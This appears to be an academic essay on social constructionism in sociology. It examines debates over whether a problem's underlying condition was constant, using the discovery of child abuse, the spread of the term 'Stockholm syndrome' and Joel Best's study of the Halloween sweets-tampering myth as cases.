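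If child abuse was discovered in the 1870s, paediatric radiologists cannot explain the discovery, because X-rays did not yet exist. Pfohl could answer that the anti-cruelty societies were concerned with something else, and that child abuse in the modern sense came later. This is reasonable, but it ties the date of discovery to how one defines the condition, which makes it harder to say that the condition was there all along.

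### What the new category changed

Hacking once wrote that child abuse was "a real evil" before anyone constructed the concept. He later criticised this sentence for conflating the behaviour with the idea, but he still holds that adults hurt a great many children in the past and that the idea of child abuse emerged in Denver around 1961.

Hacking gives several reasons for not treating child abuse as Victorian cruelty under another name. Victorian reformers thought of cruelty as something poor people did, whereas campaigners in the 1960s deliberately presented abuse as equally common in every class so that conservatives could support them too. The Victorians hated cruelty, but they did not speak of children "at risk" or regard the cruel parent as a sick person whom experts could study. They also dealt with sexual offences against children separately. Gordon (1989) casts doubt on this last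 point, having found that charity volunteers and social workers in the late nineteenth century handled incest cases daily as a normal part of an anti-cruelty society's work. Hacking may be right about the statutes and the public language, but the people who visited families seem to have connected incest with cruelty long before feminists did so publicly in the 1970s.

Hacking's larger argument concerns what happens after people adopt a classification. He calls child abuse an "interactive kind", meaning a category whose members can respond to it. Parents, children and social workers may change their behaviour in response to the category, whereas quarks do not change theirs when physicists rename them. If enough people change, experts have to revise the category, which can change behaviour again. Hacking calls this a looping effect.

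The change is easiest to see in the counts. The first national surveys in the United States, in 1967 and 1968, found about 7,000 victims of abuse and neglect. The count rose to 60,000 in 1974, 1.1 million reported cases in 1982 and 2.4 million in 1989. The definition widened over the same period, and no one believes that American parents became several hundred times more violent. David Gil, who ran the early surveys, had counted physical attacks by caretakers, but by 1982 the total also included sexual abuse and many kinds of neglect. Fewer than 70,000 of the 1982 cases came under physical abuse and neglect, and most of those were neglect. Gil later annoyed senators by proposing to count anything that hindered a child's "optimal development". The authorities confirmed about 900,000 of the 1989 reports, and one critic had argued in 1985 that nearly two thirds of reports were unfounded.

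Behaviour changed too. By 1985, campaigners in Portland, Oregon, had been so successful that men there were advised never to touch a child in public. The belief that abused children grow up to abuse their own, which Kempe's group had suggested in 1962, had a less obvious effect. Once the public accepted it, parents who had hurt a child had good reason to say that they had been hurt as children, because this partly excused what they had done. Their statements then seemed to confirm the belief. Hacking says the evidence that made the belief popular supports it poorly, but he does not call it false.

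Memory is the most difficult part of the argument. Some adults had always known that a relative abused them and were relieved when they could finally say so. Others came to see a childhood event as abuse only after they had learned the concept. One can say that the event was always abusive or that later ideas made it so, and survey results depend on the choice. The sociologist Diana Russell, who held that such events were always abusive, trained her interviewers to be sensitive to abuse within families and counted indecent exposure as well as physical contact. She found that 54 per cent of the women in her San Francisco sample had been victims before they were 18. Other American surveys gave figures for girls as low as 6 per cent.

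All this makes it hard to say that "child abuse" stayed the same between 1960 and 1990. It weakens Pfohl's argument less, because most of the looping came after the events he was explaining. Hacking's account does show that an analyst has to choose a definition before asking whether the condition was constant. Under Gil's early definition, it may have been, but under his later one the question hardly makes sense for a century in which most children went to work.

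Hacking also makes a constancy claim. He writes that, as far as anyone can tell, the number of deaths from abuse and neglect remained fairly steady while reports soared, and he takes this as initial evidence that physical abuse was not growing rapidly. He mentions weaknesses in the figures, including killings that doctors record as accidents and disputes about cot death. He could have added that better emergency care might keep deaths level while injuries increased. His argument is very close to the reasoning that Woolgar and Pawluch objected to, but he gives his evidence and never promised to avoid claims about conditions. He openly distinguishes the behaviour, which he accepts as real, from the category, whose history he tells.

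### What the X-rays added

Puddephatt objects to Pfohl on other grounds. Following Latour, he argues that Pfohl left out the role of machines. Radiologists could use X-rays to show the lasting physical damage from beatings, while psychiatrists and paediatricians could use case studies to describe the psychological damage. Together, the X-rays and case studies revealed effects that nobody had been able to demonstrate before. On this view, "child beating" refers to an act, while "child abuse" also refers to its hidden, long-term effects, so the newer term did not simply rename an unchanged condition.

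Pfohl surely knew that radiologists use X-rays, so Puddephatt's complaint must be that he explained the discovery by the radiologists' position and gave too little weight to the X-rays themselves. The complaint is persuasive. Babies cannot say what happened and bruises fade, but several fractures at different stages of healing are difficult to attribute to one fall. Teaching slides from the UNC School of Medicine (2018) cite studies in which a full set of skeletal X-rays revealed hidden fractures in 25 to 30 per cent of children under two diagnosed with physical abuse. Some of those diagnoses may have rested partly on the X-rays, so the figure is not an independent test. However, even among children whom doctors were only evaluating for abuse, the share was 11 to 13 per cent.

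The X-rays explain less about the wider category of child abuse and neglect. *Diagnostic Imaging of Child Abuse*, a statement on the use of scans, traces the medical concept to Caffey's work but notes that imaging can document physical changes in only a fairly small share of abuse and neglect cases. Imaging matters most for infants. An X-ray cannot show that a parent neglected or humiliated a child, and such cases made up much of the category's later growth.

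X-ray machines do not fully explain the timing either. Tardieu recognised fatal cruelty without them, and doctors had been using them for about fifty years when Caffey published in 1946. Doctors needed the machines, but they also needed specialists who looked at large numbers of infants' bones and colleagues who would accept what the images implied. Pfohl's account of professional positions helps to explain the delay. X-rays and professional interests together seem to explain the timing better than either does alone.

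Puddephatt's argument also depends on the claim that X-rays *revealed* the effects of beating, which implies that those effects existed before anyone took a picture. Infants in 1860 presumably had healing fractures too. In that case, doctors' knowledge changed, but the condition may have been as constant as Pfohl supposed. Puddephatt has then made an important correction by showing that evidence contributed to the new category, but he has not shown that the condition changed. He might reply that "child abuse" means the act together with effects that doctors can demonstrate, and that this combination was new. But he would still need the older fractures to explain what the radiologists found. A follower of Latour could refuse to say whether the fractures existed before the X-ray, but it would then be unclear why the X-ray persuaded anyone.

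### Following the chain

The sociologist Jared Del Rosso has turned Latour's approach into a general proposal for studying social problems. People do not make claims with words alone, he argues, so analysts should trace the chain of people, records, devices and places that supports a claim and carries it from one setting to another. He has applied this approach to the problem of torture by the United States. For the battered child, a chain might run as follows:

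1. An infant with a swollen arm arrives at a hospital, and a technician takes an X-ray.
2. A radiologist sees older fractures on the film and writes a report.
3. Kempe's group collects such reports and publishes them under one name.
4. Legislators cite the article and pass a law that obliges doctors to report similar cases.
5. Doctors fill in forms, and an agency adds them up into a national figure.
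6. A newspaper prints the figure as evidence of a growing problem.

At each step, someone converts the information into a form that is easier to pass on, and some of it can be lost. A radiologist's doubts about a particular fracture, for example, are unlikely to be reflected in the national total. A sociologist who traces these steps can see where the losses occur, while one who reads only the newspaper can study little more than its rhetoric. This advantage does not depend on deciding at the outset how much abuse there is.

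Del Rosso's proposal also answers the complaint that agnosticism leaves constructionists unable to tell very different claims apart. In the 1980s Americans made claims about satanic cults and about HIV, and an analyst who describes both only as claims misses how they differ. Del Rosso hopes that describing the chains will help other people judge which claims are correct, but he does not want sociologists to make that judgment themselves. Puddephatt goes further and treats the chain as a rough guide to reliability. His example is an American election, in which officials can point to proof of citizenship, ballots, scanners, volunteers and recounts, while people alleging fraud may have much less to point to.

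The length of the chain of people and paperwork behind a claim is, by itself, a poor guide to whether the claim is true. Around 1990, many reports in Britain alleged that satanic groups were sexually abusing children in rituals. The allegations led to police investigations and a national scare, so the chain behind them was long. Hacking describes an official inquiry under the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine that examined every public allegation over six years and found no evidence for any of them. To see that the chain was weak, one has to ask whether anything at its beginning supported the rest, and that means asking what happened to the children.

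Diagnostic tools raise the same difficulty. In 1987 two paediatricians in Cleveland, in north-east England, diagnosed sexual abuse in 121 children in about five months. They relied heavily on a physical sign that other doctors had recently described in *The Lancet*, and 67 of the children became wards of court. After a public outcry and an inquiry, 98 of the 121 were back home by July 1988. The newspapers concluded the doctors had been wrong, although the inquiry had supported nearly all the diagnoses. Hacking thinks most of the children had probably been abused, but that the sign was at best a reason to look more closely at a family. The doctors had treated it as the kind of objective proof that X-rays had provided for battered infants.

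The two chains would look much the same in a description, each with a hospital, a trained specialist, a visible sign and an article in a respected journal. To explain why one sign deserved more confidence, an analyst has to say what each can show about a child's body, which is a statement about the condition. Del Rosso can avoid making that statement by leaving the judgement to his readers, but he still accepts as fact that the film, the form and the article exist and that people used them in a certain way. Woolgar counts Latour's approach among a long succession of ways of doubting in science studies, and exempts none of them from selective scepticism. Puddephatt makes the judgement himself and takes responsibility for it, so readers can see where he has moved the line and ask a radiologist whether he is right.

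## Stockholm syndrome and strict constructionism in practice

Del Rosso and Puddephatt wanted to improve constructionism by including X-rays and other objects in the analysis. John Kitsuse had earlier tried to exclude conditions from the analysis more thoroughly. In *Vernacular Constituents of Moral Discourse* (1993), he and his former student Peter Ibarra answered Woolgar and Pawluch by renaming what constructionists study. Other sociologists read the essay as a defence of strict constructionism.

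### From conditions to categories

Spector and Kitsuse made their mistake about marijuana despite using the phrase "putative condition". "Putative" is meant to make readers suspend judgement, but "condition" still leads them to picture something behind the claims that might change or stay the same. Ibarra and Kitsuse proposed "condition-category" instead, meaning a term that people use to pick something out as a problem, such as "cruelty to children" or "child abuse". A sociologist can ask who used each of these terms, and when, without assuming that both name the same thing.

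Strict constructionists still have plenty to study. Ibarra and Adorjan mention the names people give a problem, their rules for deciding what counts as a case, the causes and remedies they propose, and the ways they measure the problem. People learn these categories from one another and use them in public, so a researcher can watch the categories change.

Ibarra and Kitsuse also treated debunking as something participants do. A journalist shows that a charity has inflated a figure, or an opponent accuses a campaigner of wanting publicity, and the campaigner responds. The sociologist can describe the whole exchange without judging who is right. Likewise, when a rival accuses the agency that redefined marijuana of empire-building, the sociologist can report the accusation as part of the dispute without adopting it as the explanation.

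Researchers can still rely on the constancy premise when they treat words as equivalent. Ibarra and Adorjan give the example of a researcher who compares newspaper stories about young offenders over several decades. The meanings of "young" and "criminal" may have shifted in that time, so the researcher has to decide that the stories are similar enough to compare. They use the example to explain Woolgar and Pawluch's original complaint, but it applies just as well to condition-categories, because somebody has to decide which words belong to one category, and the people who used the words may never have considered this.

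A larger gap concerns sociologists' own concepts and methods. Woolgar and Pawluch had complained that constructionists treat these as solid but other people's definitions as fluid. Ibarra acknowledged in 2008 that neither the 1993 essay nor anyone else had dealt with this part of the critique, and he and Adorjan repeated the admission ten years later. The sociologist Melvin Pollner had already raised the problem in his reply to the essay when it came out, writing that the new version removed objectivism from the topic but "retains objectivism at the level of analysis". He suggested studying how different kinds of argument invite or resist radical questioning, and thought that sociologists could learn from their own failures to escape such limits.

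Spector told Caniglia and Recchi that he had puzzled over the essay for more than twenty years and still did not find "condition-category" useful. He saw it as a kind of literary criticism of words and phrases and found no "program for a vigorous research agenda" in it. A study of a single phrase is a good way to test his criticism.

### A name for what the hostages felt

On 23 August 1973 a career criminal named Jan-Erik Olsson took four people hostage at Kreditbanken, a Stockholm bank, where a former prison mate later joined him. By the end of the six-day siege, the hostages seemed to have formed some kind of positive relationship with the two men. According to *The history of Stockholm syndrome* (2013), the psychiatrist and criminologist Nils Bejerot reportedly coined the term to explain this, and another psychiatrist, Frank Ochberg, later defined the syndrome for the FBI and Scotland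 Yard.

The existence of Stockholm syndrome remains in doubt. The encyclopedia article *Stockholm syndrome* calls it a "proposed condition" and a "contested illness". Its supposed causes are so rare and particular that it is hard to find enough people for a statistically useful study. One of the hostages, Kristin Enmark, had criticised the authorities and explained why before Bejerot offered his diagnosis. The diagnosis, if correct, makes her reasons partly a symptom; otherwise, it gave Bejerot, a psychiatrist, a way to avoid answering them.

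Michael Adorjan, Antony Christensen, Benjamin Kelly and Dorothy Pawluch examined the term "Stockholm syndrome" in *Stockholm Syndrome as Vernacular Resource* (2012). A vernacular resource, in Ibarra and Kitsuse's sense, is an ordinary expression that people use to make or resist a claim. Pawluch had helped to make the charge of ontological gerrymandering and Christensen had written a thesis about it, so the group knew the charge unusually well and was as well placed as anyone to write a constructionist study without repeating earlier mistakes.

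The researchers wanted to know how people came to use "Stockholm syndrome", a name for the behaviour of hostages, to talk about battered women, abused children, prostitutes, members of cults and even pets. They searched for the term in two large databases, Factiva and LexisNexis, and charted its mentions. According to Puddephatt, they found that it spread first through writing on psychiatry and criminology and then to subjects far removed from bank robberies. Sociologists call this domain expansion, meaning that people stretch a category to cover new kinds of case.

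The authors did not say whether the syndrome exists. Their main finding was that a speaker can use the label to dismiss someone's view without discussing it, or to discredit it before the person has spoken. One of their cases was Yvonne Ridley, a journalist who converted to Islam after being held captive by the Taliban. Ridley thought that people in the West could not understand why a Western woman would make that choice, and so feared and attacked it. She said, "The easiest thing they can come up with is Stockholm Syndrome."

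The finding also fits Enmark's case, and it explains why the label might appeal to people who have never met a hostage. If a woman says she stays with a violent husband because she loves him, a friend who can't believe this can either argue with her or attribute her words to the syndrome. Attributing them to the syndrome is easier, and nothing the woman says is then likely to change the friend's mind, because someone with the syndrome would be expected to defend her husband sincerely.

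Not every use of the label dismisses someone's stated reasons. A pet states no reasons, so someone who says a cat has Stockholm syndrome is presumably joking or making a point about owners. People can also use a label of this kind on their own behalf. Ibarra and Adorjan describe Donileen Loseke's study of a shelter for battered women, where staff used "battered woman syndrome" to explain why a woman returned to her abuser. Residents who broke the shelter's rules could use the same syndrome as an excuse. The label protected the women from blame, although it still implied that they had not quite chosen what they did. Dismissal is probably one common use of such terms among several, but counting mentions cannot show how common it is.

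The study is a content analysis of words, as Spector feared, but it still answers part of his complaint. Four sociologists followed the phrase "Stockholm syndrome" through several fields and learned something about how people argue, without needing to study hostages themselves.

### The facts the study relies on

Puddephatt admires the article, and thinks that its best parts are the ones in which the authors make factual assertions of their own. He picks out these:

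- The term originated in Sweden in 1974.
- It spread through psychiatry and criminology, and then to other subjects.
- Mentions in searchable databases are a measure of that spread.
- People in many settings use the term to neutralise views they oppose, perhaps without being fully aware of it.

The four assertions he lists do not show that the paper breaks the strict rule, because none of them is about whether captives bond with their captors. As Ibarra and Adorjan explain, Kitsuse wanted researchers to suspend judgement about whatever the participants were complaining of, and only as far as the study required. He never asked sociologists to doubt that people make claims or that they make them in particular places, so they can still say when a phrase appeared in print, which is a fact about the claims themselves.

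The list is better evidence for the gap Ibarra admitted to, because the assertions depend on tools the authors take for granted. The date is a small example. The siege was in August 1973, so 1974 may be the year the phrase first appeared in print, or a mistake. Finding out would require checking Swedish newspapers and deciding what counts as a first use.

The charts raise a more serious question, because mentions of almost any phrase will increase if a database adds newspapers every year. A researcher who reads a rising count as the spread of a phrase has to assume that coverage stayed about the same, or correct for its growth. The assumption is the constancy premise again, applied to an archive instead of the drug. The order in which the term reached different fields is probably more reliable evidence than the totals, provided that the database covered those fields from the start. A search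 also cannot distinguish a psychiatrist's diagnosis from a sports writer's joke about the supporters of a losing team, so somebody has to read the articles to tell them apart.

The assertion that people use the label to neutralise opposing views is the hardest to keep within the strict rule, but it can be a statement about effects alone. Suppose a police negotiator correctly says that a freed hostage has Stockholm syndrome. Other people will still take the hostage's opinions less seriously after hearing it. The label neutralises those opinions whether or not the diagnosis is sound, so someone agnostic about the diagnosis can report the effect.

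Saying that people use a diagnosis to dismiss arguments they dislike will not sound neutral to most readers, because it suggests that those people had no better grounds for the diagnosis. Spector warned of this in his interview, borrowing Prudence Rains's remark that a decision about what people are reacting to tends to turn into a judgement on whether their reaction is warranted. A sociologist who describes a diagnosis as a rhetorical device, without mentioning that it may be accurate, nudges the reader towards thinking it false.

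Ridley's part in the article makes this worse. She was a participant in the dispute, and her remark about fear and incomprehension was an attempt to debunk her critics. By Ibarra and Kitsuse's rule, a sociologist should record it as her move in the argument. According to Puddephatt, Adorjan and his colleagues used her words to help explain how the label works. If so, they came close to accepting one side's account of the other side's motives, which is what Woolgar had objected to in the sociology of science thirty years before. Her account may be accurate, but her critics would no doubt have said that they were worried about her, and an agnostic has no reason to prefer her version to theirs.

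### Mead and the evidence for claims

Puddephatt's main argument goes further than the list. He asks why constructionists call conditions putative but never use the word for the claims.

He builds the argument on Mead, who divided the self into an "I" that acts and a "me" that a person can look back on. Nobody can observe the "I" as it acts, because by the time people notice what they were thinking, the moment has passed. They know even their own minds only by examining past moments as objects. Other people's minds are harder to know, since the only evidence is what they say and do.

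A sociologist who wants to know what someone claimed has to infer it from imperfect evidence. The person speaks, a machine records the sound, and the researcher types out the words and decides what they meant. Errors can occur at any step, since people misspeak, and listeners mishear them or miss the irony. A criminologist who estimates the rate of youth crime also relies on imperfect evidence, such as police records and surveys. Puddephatt asks why a transcript should be better evidence of a claim than statistics are of a crime rate. Mead considered the two inferences to be of the same kind.

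The Stockholm case supports him, because a fact about the condition is more certain there than a fact about a claim. Hardly anyone would dispute that the siege lasted six days, but what Enmark meant by her criticisms is much less certain, because she spoke under great strain and other people have interpreted her words ever since. Ridley's remark is another example, a claim that has passed through several sources. Puddephatt introduces it as something she "writes", but he took it from the 2012 article, which took it from a 2007 piece about her by a writer named Csillag. She may have written the words or spoken them to a reporter, and the difference could matter to someone studying her style of argument.

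Puddephatt is right that claims are not always easier to know than conditions. The argument refutes the view that researchers should avoid conditions because only claims are knowable, but it is less effective against other reasons for avoiding them. A historian of music, for example, may leave out the composers' finances without believing that bank records are less reliable than scores. Constructionists have sometimes written as though only claims were knowable, and Mead's argument is a good reason for them to stop writing this way.

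The argument also leaves out a practical difference. Two sociologists who disagree about what a newspaper printed can usually settle the matter by looking at the newspaper, but to settle whether Ridley had Stockholm syndrome they would need an agreed definition, a psychological examination and some way of telling a symptom from a sincere conversion. Both conclusions are inferences, as Mead held, but the second takes far more steps. A sociologist has reason to prefer the shorter inference, though only because this condition is so hard to examine. The preference would be reversed if the condition in question were the length of the siege.

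Puddephatt concludes that analysts should doubt whatever people are actively disputing and accept what is settled, whether it concerns claims or conditions. He thinks that Adorjan and his colleagues followed this rule without realizing it. They accepted the history of the term, which was uncontroversial, and stayed neutral about the syndrome, which psychiatrists dispute and sociologists are not specially qualified to judge. They then advanced a risky thesis of their own.

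Puddephatt borrows the rule from sociologists of science who chose to study ongoing controversies. One of them, Harry Collins, followed the physicist Joseph Weber, who said in the 1970s that he had detected gravitational waves. Collins thought Weber's critics had won largely by damaging his credibility. In 2016, scientists using a far more sensitive detector announced that they had found such waves, and Puddephatt takes this as a warning that nobody can tell how a controversy will end. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the announcement showed that the waves exist but not that Weber had detected them. Weber's critics could still have been right about his instruments.

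A bigger drawback of the rule is that it depends on somebody having started an argument. For years, few experts objected when American psychiatrists and textbook writers classed homosexuality as a disorder. A sociologist who accepted whatever was settled would have accepted that classification too, just when a sceptical study would have been most useful. Puddephatt can answer that pragmatists revise their views when new evidence turns up, but somebody has to look for that evidence, and people seldom do when they regard a question as closed. The strict rule is cruder but would have worked better here, because it requires the sociologist to suspend judgement whether or not anyone else has.

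### Assumptions in the language

Best made two objections to strictness in a chapter published alongside Ibarra and Kitsuse's essay in 1993. One is that people can only describe the world in words, and words carry assumptions about what the world contains, so a sociologist who chooses one word over another has already taken some things as real. Best has since written that a careful reader will find ontological gerrymandering in any study announced as strict constructionist, and in Ibarra and Kitsuse's theory as well.

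Many of the words used in the Stockholm case can assume what is in dispute. "Hostage" and "captor" seem harmless when describing a bank robbery, but calling a husband a "captor" assumes that his wife is not free to leave, which she may deny. "Battered woman" has a similar effect, as Loseke's shelter workers found when residents refused the description.

Ibarra and Adorjan hold up Valerie Jenness's study of COYOTE, an organisation of prostitutes and their supporters founded in San Francisco, as a model of agnostic research. Jenness observed the group, interviewed its members and followed its arguments, first with the police in the early 1970s, then with feminists, and then with people who blamed prostitutes for spreading AIDS. She did not rely on an objective account of prostitution. Yet in praising her, Ibarra and Adorjan lapse from this agnosticism by writing that the prevailing ideas about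 prostitution had silenced the women involved in it. That is a claim about the women's situation, which COYOTE itself could have made.

Best's argument shows that no one can write without assumptions, but not that everyone must make assumptions about the condition under study, which are the only ones the strict rule forbids. An author can write "the man she lived with" in place of "her captor", as Rains wrote of "reactions that impute mental illness". The phrase still assumes that there was a man and that the two shared a house, but it leaves open whether she was a captive. Such care is tiring, and authors will sometimes lapse over a whole book, but the rule may still improve what they write.

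His other objection is that strictness "places unreasonable constraints" on sociologists by ruling out useful questions. Ibarra and Adorjan mention the questions of why claimants make their claims and how good their arguments and evidence are. Best's example was the American campaign against satanism. By the late 1980s, speakers on television talk shows and at seminars for police officers were describing a secret network that abused children and practised human sacrifice. Most people who hear this want to know whether there was any evidence for it, and would find it strange if a sociologist who had spent years studying the campaign declined to say.

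Ibarra and Kitsuse answer that the sociologist can report what the sceptics said. If a detective looked for the bodies and found none, this belongs in the history of the dispute, and readers can draw the obvious conclusion. This works well when a competent sceptic has checked the claim, but it doesn't help when nobody has checked, or when the only people who have checked have an interest in the result. In those cases, a sociologist who knows the records may be the best person to look, but under the strict rule they have to wait for someone else to do it.

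The same limit affects the study of Stockholm syndrome. Adorjan and his colleagues could show that people use the label to discount what others say, but not how often the label is deserved. Someone who works in a women's shelter would want to know that, because she has to decide whether to believe a resident who wants to go home. If most women given the label really have lost the ability to judge their situation, the finding is a curiosity about language, but if hardly any have, it describes a widespread injustice. The article may be compatible with either case, so its importance depends on a fact it doesn't establish.

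Best is less convincing when he suggests that strict constructionism led its supporters away from research and into abstract theory. Some did write many essays, but Jenness spent time with activists and Loseke with shelter workers. Spector, who was impatient with theoretical hair-splitting, admired both. The Stockholm article is also research, even if one doubts its charts. The strict rule makes some questions impossible to answer, but researchers can still study others.

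### Two defences of strictness

Schneider would accept much of this but deny that it counts against the method. He regards agnosticism as a decision about data, not about reality, so sociologists may treat a participant's statement about a condition as part of the dispute but may not use it as their own explanation. For example, a hostage's remark that the police frightened her more than the robbers is evidence of how she argued. A sociologist who said that the police really were the greater danger, and that her attitude was therefore reasonable, would be arguing her case for her.

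He applies this to motives as well, which is relevant to Best's complaint that strict constructionists cannot ask why people make claims. Spector and Kitsuse took from C. Wright Mills the idea that motives and values are things people talk about. People cite values to defend what they want and impute motives to discredit their opponents. A sociologist can study this talk without deciding what anyone's true motive was. The approach suits Stockholm syndrome particularly well, because anyone who says a person has it is overruling the motive that person gave and supplying another.

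Schneider sees contextual constructionism as a return to the "reasonable compromise" that Spector and Kitsuse had already rejected. His restriction on data is a strong reply to Mead's argument. He can agree that claims and conditions are both uncertain, because he never based the distinction on certainty. The restriction also answers most of Puddephatt's list, since the history of a phrase is the kind of data he allows. It is a weaker reply to the finding that people use the label to neutralise opponents without realising it. The sociologist has noticed a pattern that no participant need have mentioned, and offers it as a better account of the speakers' conduct than their own. Schneider criticises the functionalists for claiming to "know better" than ordinary people. He was thinking of moral judgements, and the Stockholm article makes no explicit one, but it does claim to know better than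 the speakers what they were doing.

It would be foolish to forbid this, because a sociologist who could report only what the participants already knew would have little to tell them. But the restriction on data then does not protect the most interesting step in the article, so the article has to defend that step in the ordinary way, with examples and a fair look at the cases that don't fit.

Pawluch's defence is more modest. By 2019 she had conceded that nobody can be perfectly strict, as she and Woolgar had suspected in 1985, but she still argued that being "stricter" benefits research. In Puddephatt's summary, the chief benefit is that sociologists avoid getting caught up in the political causes they study and can concentrate on understanding how each side argues. They also avoid committing too early to a view of the facts that may turn out to be wrong. Puddephatt, who argued with her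 about this for years as a graduate student, disagrees with her theory but applauds the discipline of trying to be stricter.

The word "stricter" matters because Best's demonstration that everyone makes assumptions refutes a rule that permits none but does little to weaken the case for making fewer. Historians know they cannot be wholly impartial, but most still think it worth trying. Woolgar's "strident agnosticism" is a similar ideal.

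Analysts who want to make fewer assumptions do need a way to decide which ones to drop, and Pawluch's answer, that they should choose with their purposes in mind, leaves a lot to judgement. The choice was easy in the Stockholm study because psychiatrists had not agreed on whether the syndrome exists, the authors had no means of finding out, and they could trace the term's uses without knowing. If they had begun by declaring the syndrome a myth, many readers would have stopped to argue about that, and the authors would probably have looked less carefully at people who used the term in good faith.

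A stricter approach would also have improved the article where it was weakest. The authors could have presented Ridley's explanation as her side of a dispute, then found out what reasons her critics gave. Some of them may have known about the siege and seen a real resemblance. Others may have used the first phrase that came to mind, as she thought. Either way, the authors would have had better evidence for their thesis than the word of someone who had good reason to resent the label.

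## Halloween sadism, eugenics and contextual constructionism in practice

Joel Best wanted sociologists to be free to check claims for themselves, which the strict rule does not allow. In 1989 he distinguished strict from contextual constructionism. Best says contextual work aims to understand how and why the public becomes concerned about particular issues, which means studying the culture, social structure and history around the claims. He credits the approach with many hundreds of studies.

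Contextual constructionism allows a sociologist to check a claim against evidence about the condition. It also allows the sociologist to explain a claim by its setting, as a historian does when connecting a fear of strangers with the growth of cities. These two practices need separate defences. Best's own study of Halloween sweets depends mainly on checking, whereas a 1992 exchange about eugenics centred on explanation by setting.

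### Razor blades in apples

At Halloween, American children go from door to door collecting sweets, often from strangers. For decades parents have heard that some of these strangers poison the sweets or hide razor blades in apples. As a graduate student, Best could not understand why anybody would do this. When he said so, his outraged friends told him that this was just what people like that do. Eventually he decided to find out whether it had happened.

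For *The Razor Blade in the Apple*, Best and Horiuchi (1985) read the Halloween stories in the New York Times, the Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times and the Fresno Bee from 1958 to 1984 and found 76 specific incidents and allusions to hundreds more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Halloween Distortion* (1985). The Northern Star's *Study defines myth of tampered treats* (1991) reports that only 20 of the 76 involved an injury and that two of those injuries were fatal. The Museum of Hoaxes, a website, describes the other 18 as minor.

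No stranger was responsible for either death. In 1970 a five-year-old boy in Detroit died after eating heroin he had found at his uncle's home. To protect the uncle, the family claimed that the heroin had come from the boy's Halloween sweets. In 1974 an eight-year-old in Texas died from cyanide that his father had put in his sweets for the insurance money. The state later executed the father. Best suspects that he believed the stories about Halloween poisoners and expected one more death to pass unnoticed.

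Best thought that most of the remaining incidents were hoaxes, often by the children themselves. A child who claims to have found a pin in a chocolate bar gets attention from parents and perhaps from the police and a reporter. In Best's favourite case, a boy showed his parents a half-eaten bar and said that it had ant poison on it. A test found the poison on the end he had not bitten.

Best has updated the research ever since. By 1988 he had 78 cases, and The Independent's *The Halloween poisoner has US in his grip* later put the number of alleged cases at 90. *Halloween Sadism* (Best, 2005), a file on his university's website, lists the deaths that people first blamed on tampered treats. Follow-up stories gave a different explanation for every one. He told Michigan Public (2023) that he still knew of no child killed or seriously hurt by a stranger's treat since 1958. Some less serious cases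 may be genuine. The Source Weekly, an Oregon newspaper, mentions a Minneapolis man charged in 2000 with adulterating a substance.

### Would a killing have reached the papers?

All of this depends on newspapers reporting such cases. Best told the Los Angeles Times (*Readers Angry but Still Unable to Find Case of Halloween Horror*, 1989) that he and his students had searched newspapers "assuming that any story this horrible would certainly be well reported". If editors often ignored such stories, finding none would prove little.

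The assumption is strong for killings. The main papers in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago all covered the poisoning in Texas, despite the distance. Newspapers also blamed sweets for deaths that had nothing to do with strangers, so they evidently did not wait for proof. They were therefore more likely to report a Halloween murder that never happened than to miss a real one.

Best's argument does not require newspapers to report every killing. Suppose that each killing had only an even chance of appearing in the papers he read. If there had been five killings, the chance that all five went unreported would be about 3 per cent (0.5⁵). Best can therefore rule out frequent killings even if newspaper coverage was unreliable. He cannot rule out a single one, because even if the papers reported nine killings in ten, one killing would have a 10 per cent chance of going unreported. His conclusion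 has about the right strength. He writes that he can't say it has never happened, but "can say with great confidence that it isn't common".

This calculation treats the omissions as independent. It would be misleading if doctors regularly mistook a certain kind of poisoning for an infection, because reporters would then miss every such death, however eager they were for the story. Best has added a discussion of the medical literature to his file, which helps a little because doctors and editors choose what to publish for different reasons. But a doctor who mistook a poisoning for an infection would not have published it as a poisoning either.

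The assumption is less secure for serious injuries and weak for small ones. If a child in Ohio needed two stitches in his lip, a local paper might have reported it, or no paper at all, and a search of four newspapers from three states would not have found the case. Best has sometimes gone further than his evidence allows, as when he told The Independent that he could find no evidence that "any child has ever been injured by a contaminated treat" from Halloween. Taken literally, this means that all 18 minor injuries were hoaxes or mistakes. That may be so, since The Source Weekly reports that detailed follow-ups in 1972 and 1982 traced nearly all the reports they examined to children or parents, but a few could still have been genuine.

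Other evidence for Best's view is less useful than it looks. By 1985, Valley Presbyterian Hospital in Los Angeles had X-rayed sweets free of charge for four years without finding any metal. However, the Los Angeles Times reported in 1989 that X-rays detect only about 14 per cent of foreign objects in treats and cannot detect poison. The fact that the hospital's emergency room had seen no unusual injuries related to Halloween is better evidence, because a child's cut mouth would have been noticed even if an X-ray had missed the blade.

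Best relies on newspapers, even though other constructionists study them as sources of exaggeration. Woolgar and Pawluch's complaint about selective doubt applies here, because Best doubts the report of a razor blade but accepts the later report that the child had put it there. He has a reason to treat the two reports differently, though. Editors gain more from publishing a story about a Halloween murderer than from withdrawing it, so a retraction is better evidence than the original. Similarly, because newspaper editors like sensational stories, the absence of such a story from newspapers is stronger evidence than its absence from a medical journal would be. Best told Vice that he considered this absence "fairly strong evidence".

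The same newspapers would be a poor guide to how often people tampered with sweets. Best and Horiuchi found 76 incidents in 27 years, or nearly three a year, but the total rose by only two in the next four years. Children may have tired of the trick, or editors may have become more suspicious, partly because of Best, who appeared on the *Today* show in 1985 and gave dozens of interviews that year. Anyone who concludes that tampering declined must assume that editors' habits stayed the same, which is another constancy premise. The finding that no stranger killed a child rests on a weaker assumption, that newspapers throughout the period were reasonably likely to report a killing.

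By Spector and Kitsuse's standard, Best has become a claims-maker. Every October reporters telephone him, and he tells them that parents have little to worry about. A future historian of the Halloween scare will have to include him. That doesn't make his search any worse, and the newspapers he read for the original study were published before he was famous. A strict constructionist could have quoted sceptics instead, such as the Los Angeles police commander who said in 1985 that most reports of blades and needles had turned out to be inaccurate. But the commander was speaking from experience of one city, while Best covered 27 years, gave his sources and stated the assumption a critic would have to challenge.

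### Why people believed it

Once Best had concluded that strangers were not poisoning children, he could ask why so many people thought they were. He and Horiuchi explained the belief by its social setting, dating the legend's national prominence to the early 1970s and connecting it with growing fears for children's safety. In 1985 Best also mentioned increased publicity about incest, child abuse and kidnapping. Best and Horiuchi described contemporary legends as "unconstructed social problems", meaning fears that no claims-maker has yet turned into a political issue.

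The description fits most of the story, since nobody founded a national movement against Halloween poisoners, but it fits New Jersey less well. Shortly before Halloween in 1968, the state's legislature passed a law mandating prison for anyone caught booby-trapping apples. Somebody there had evidently made the fear a political issue two years before the death in Detroit.

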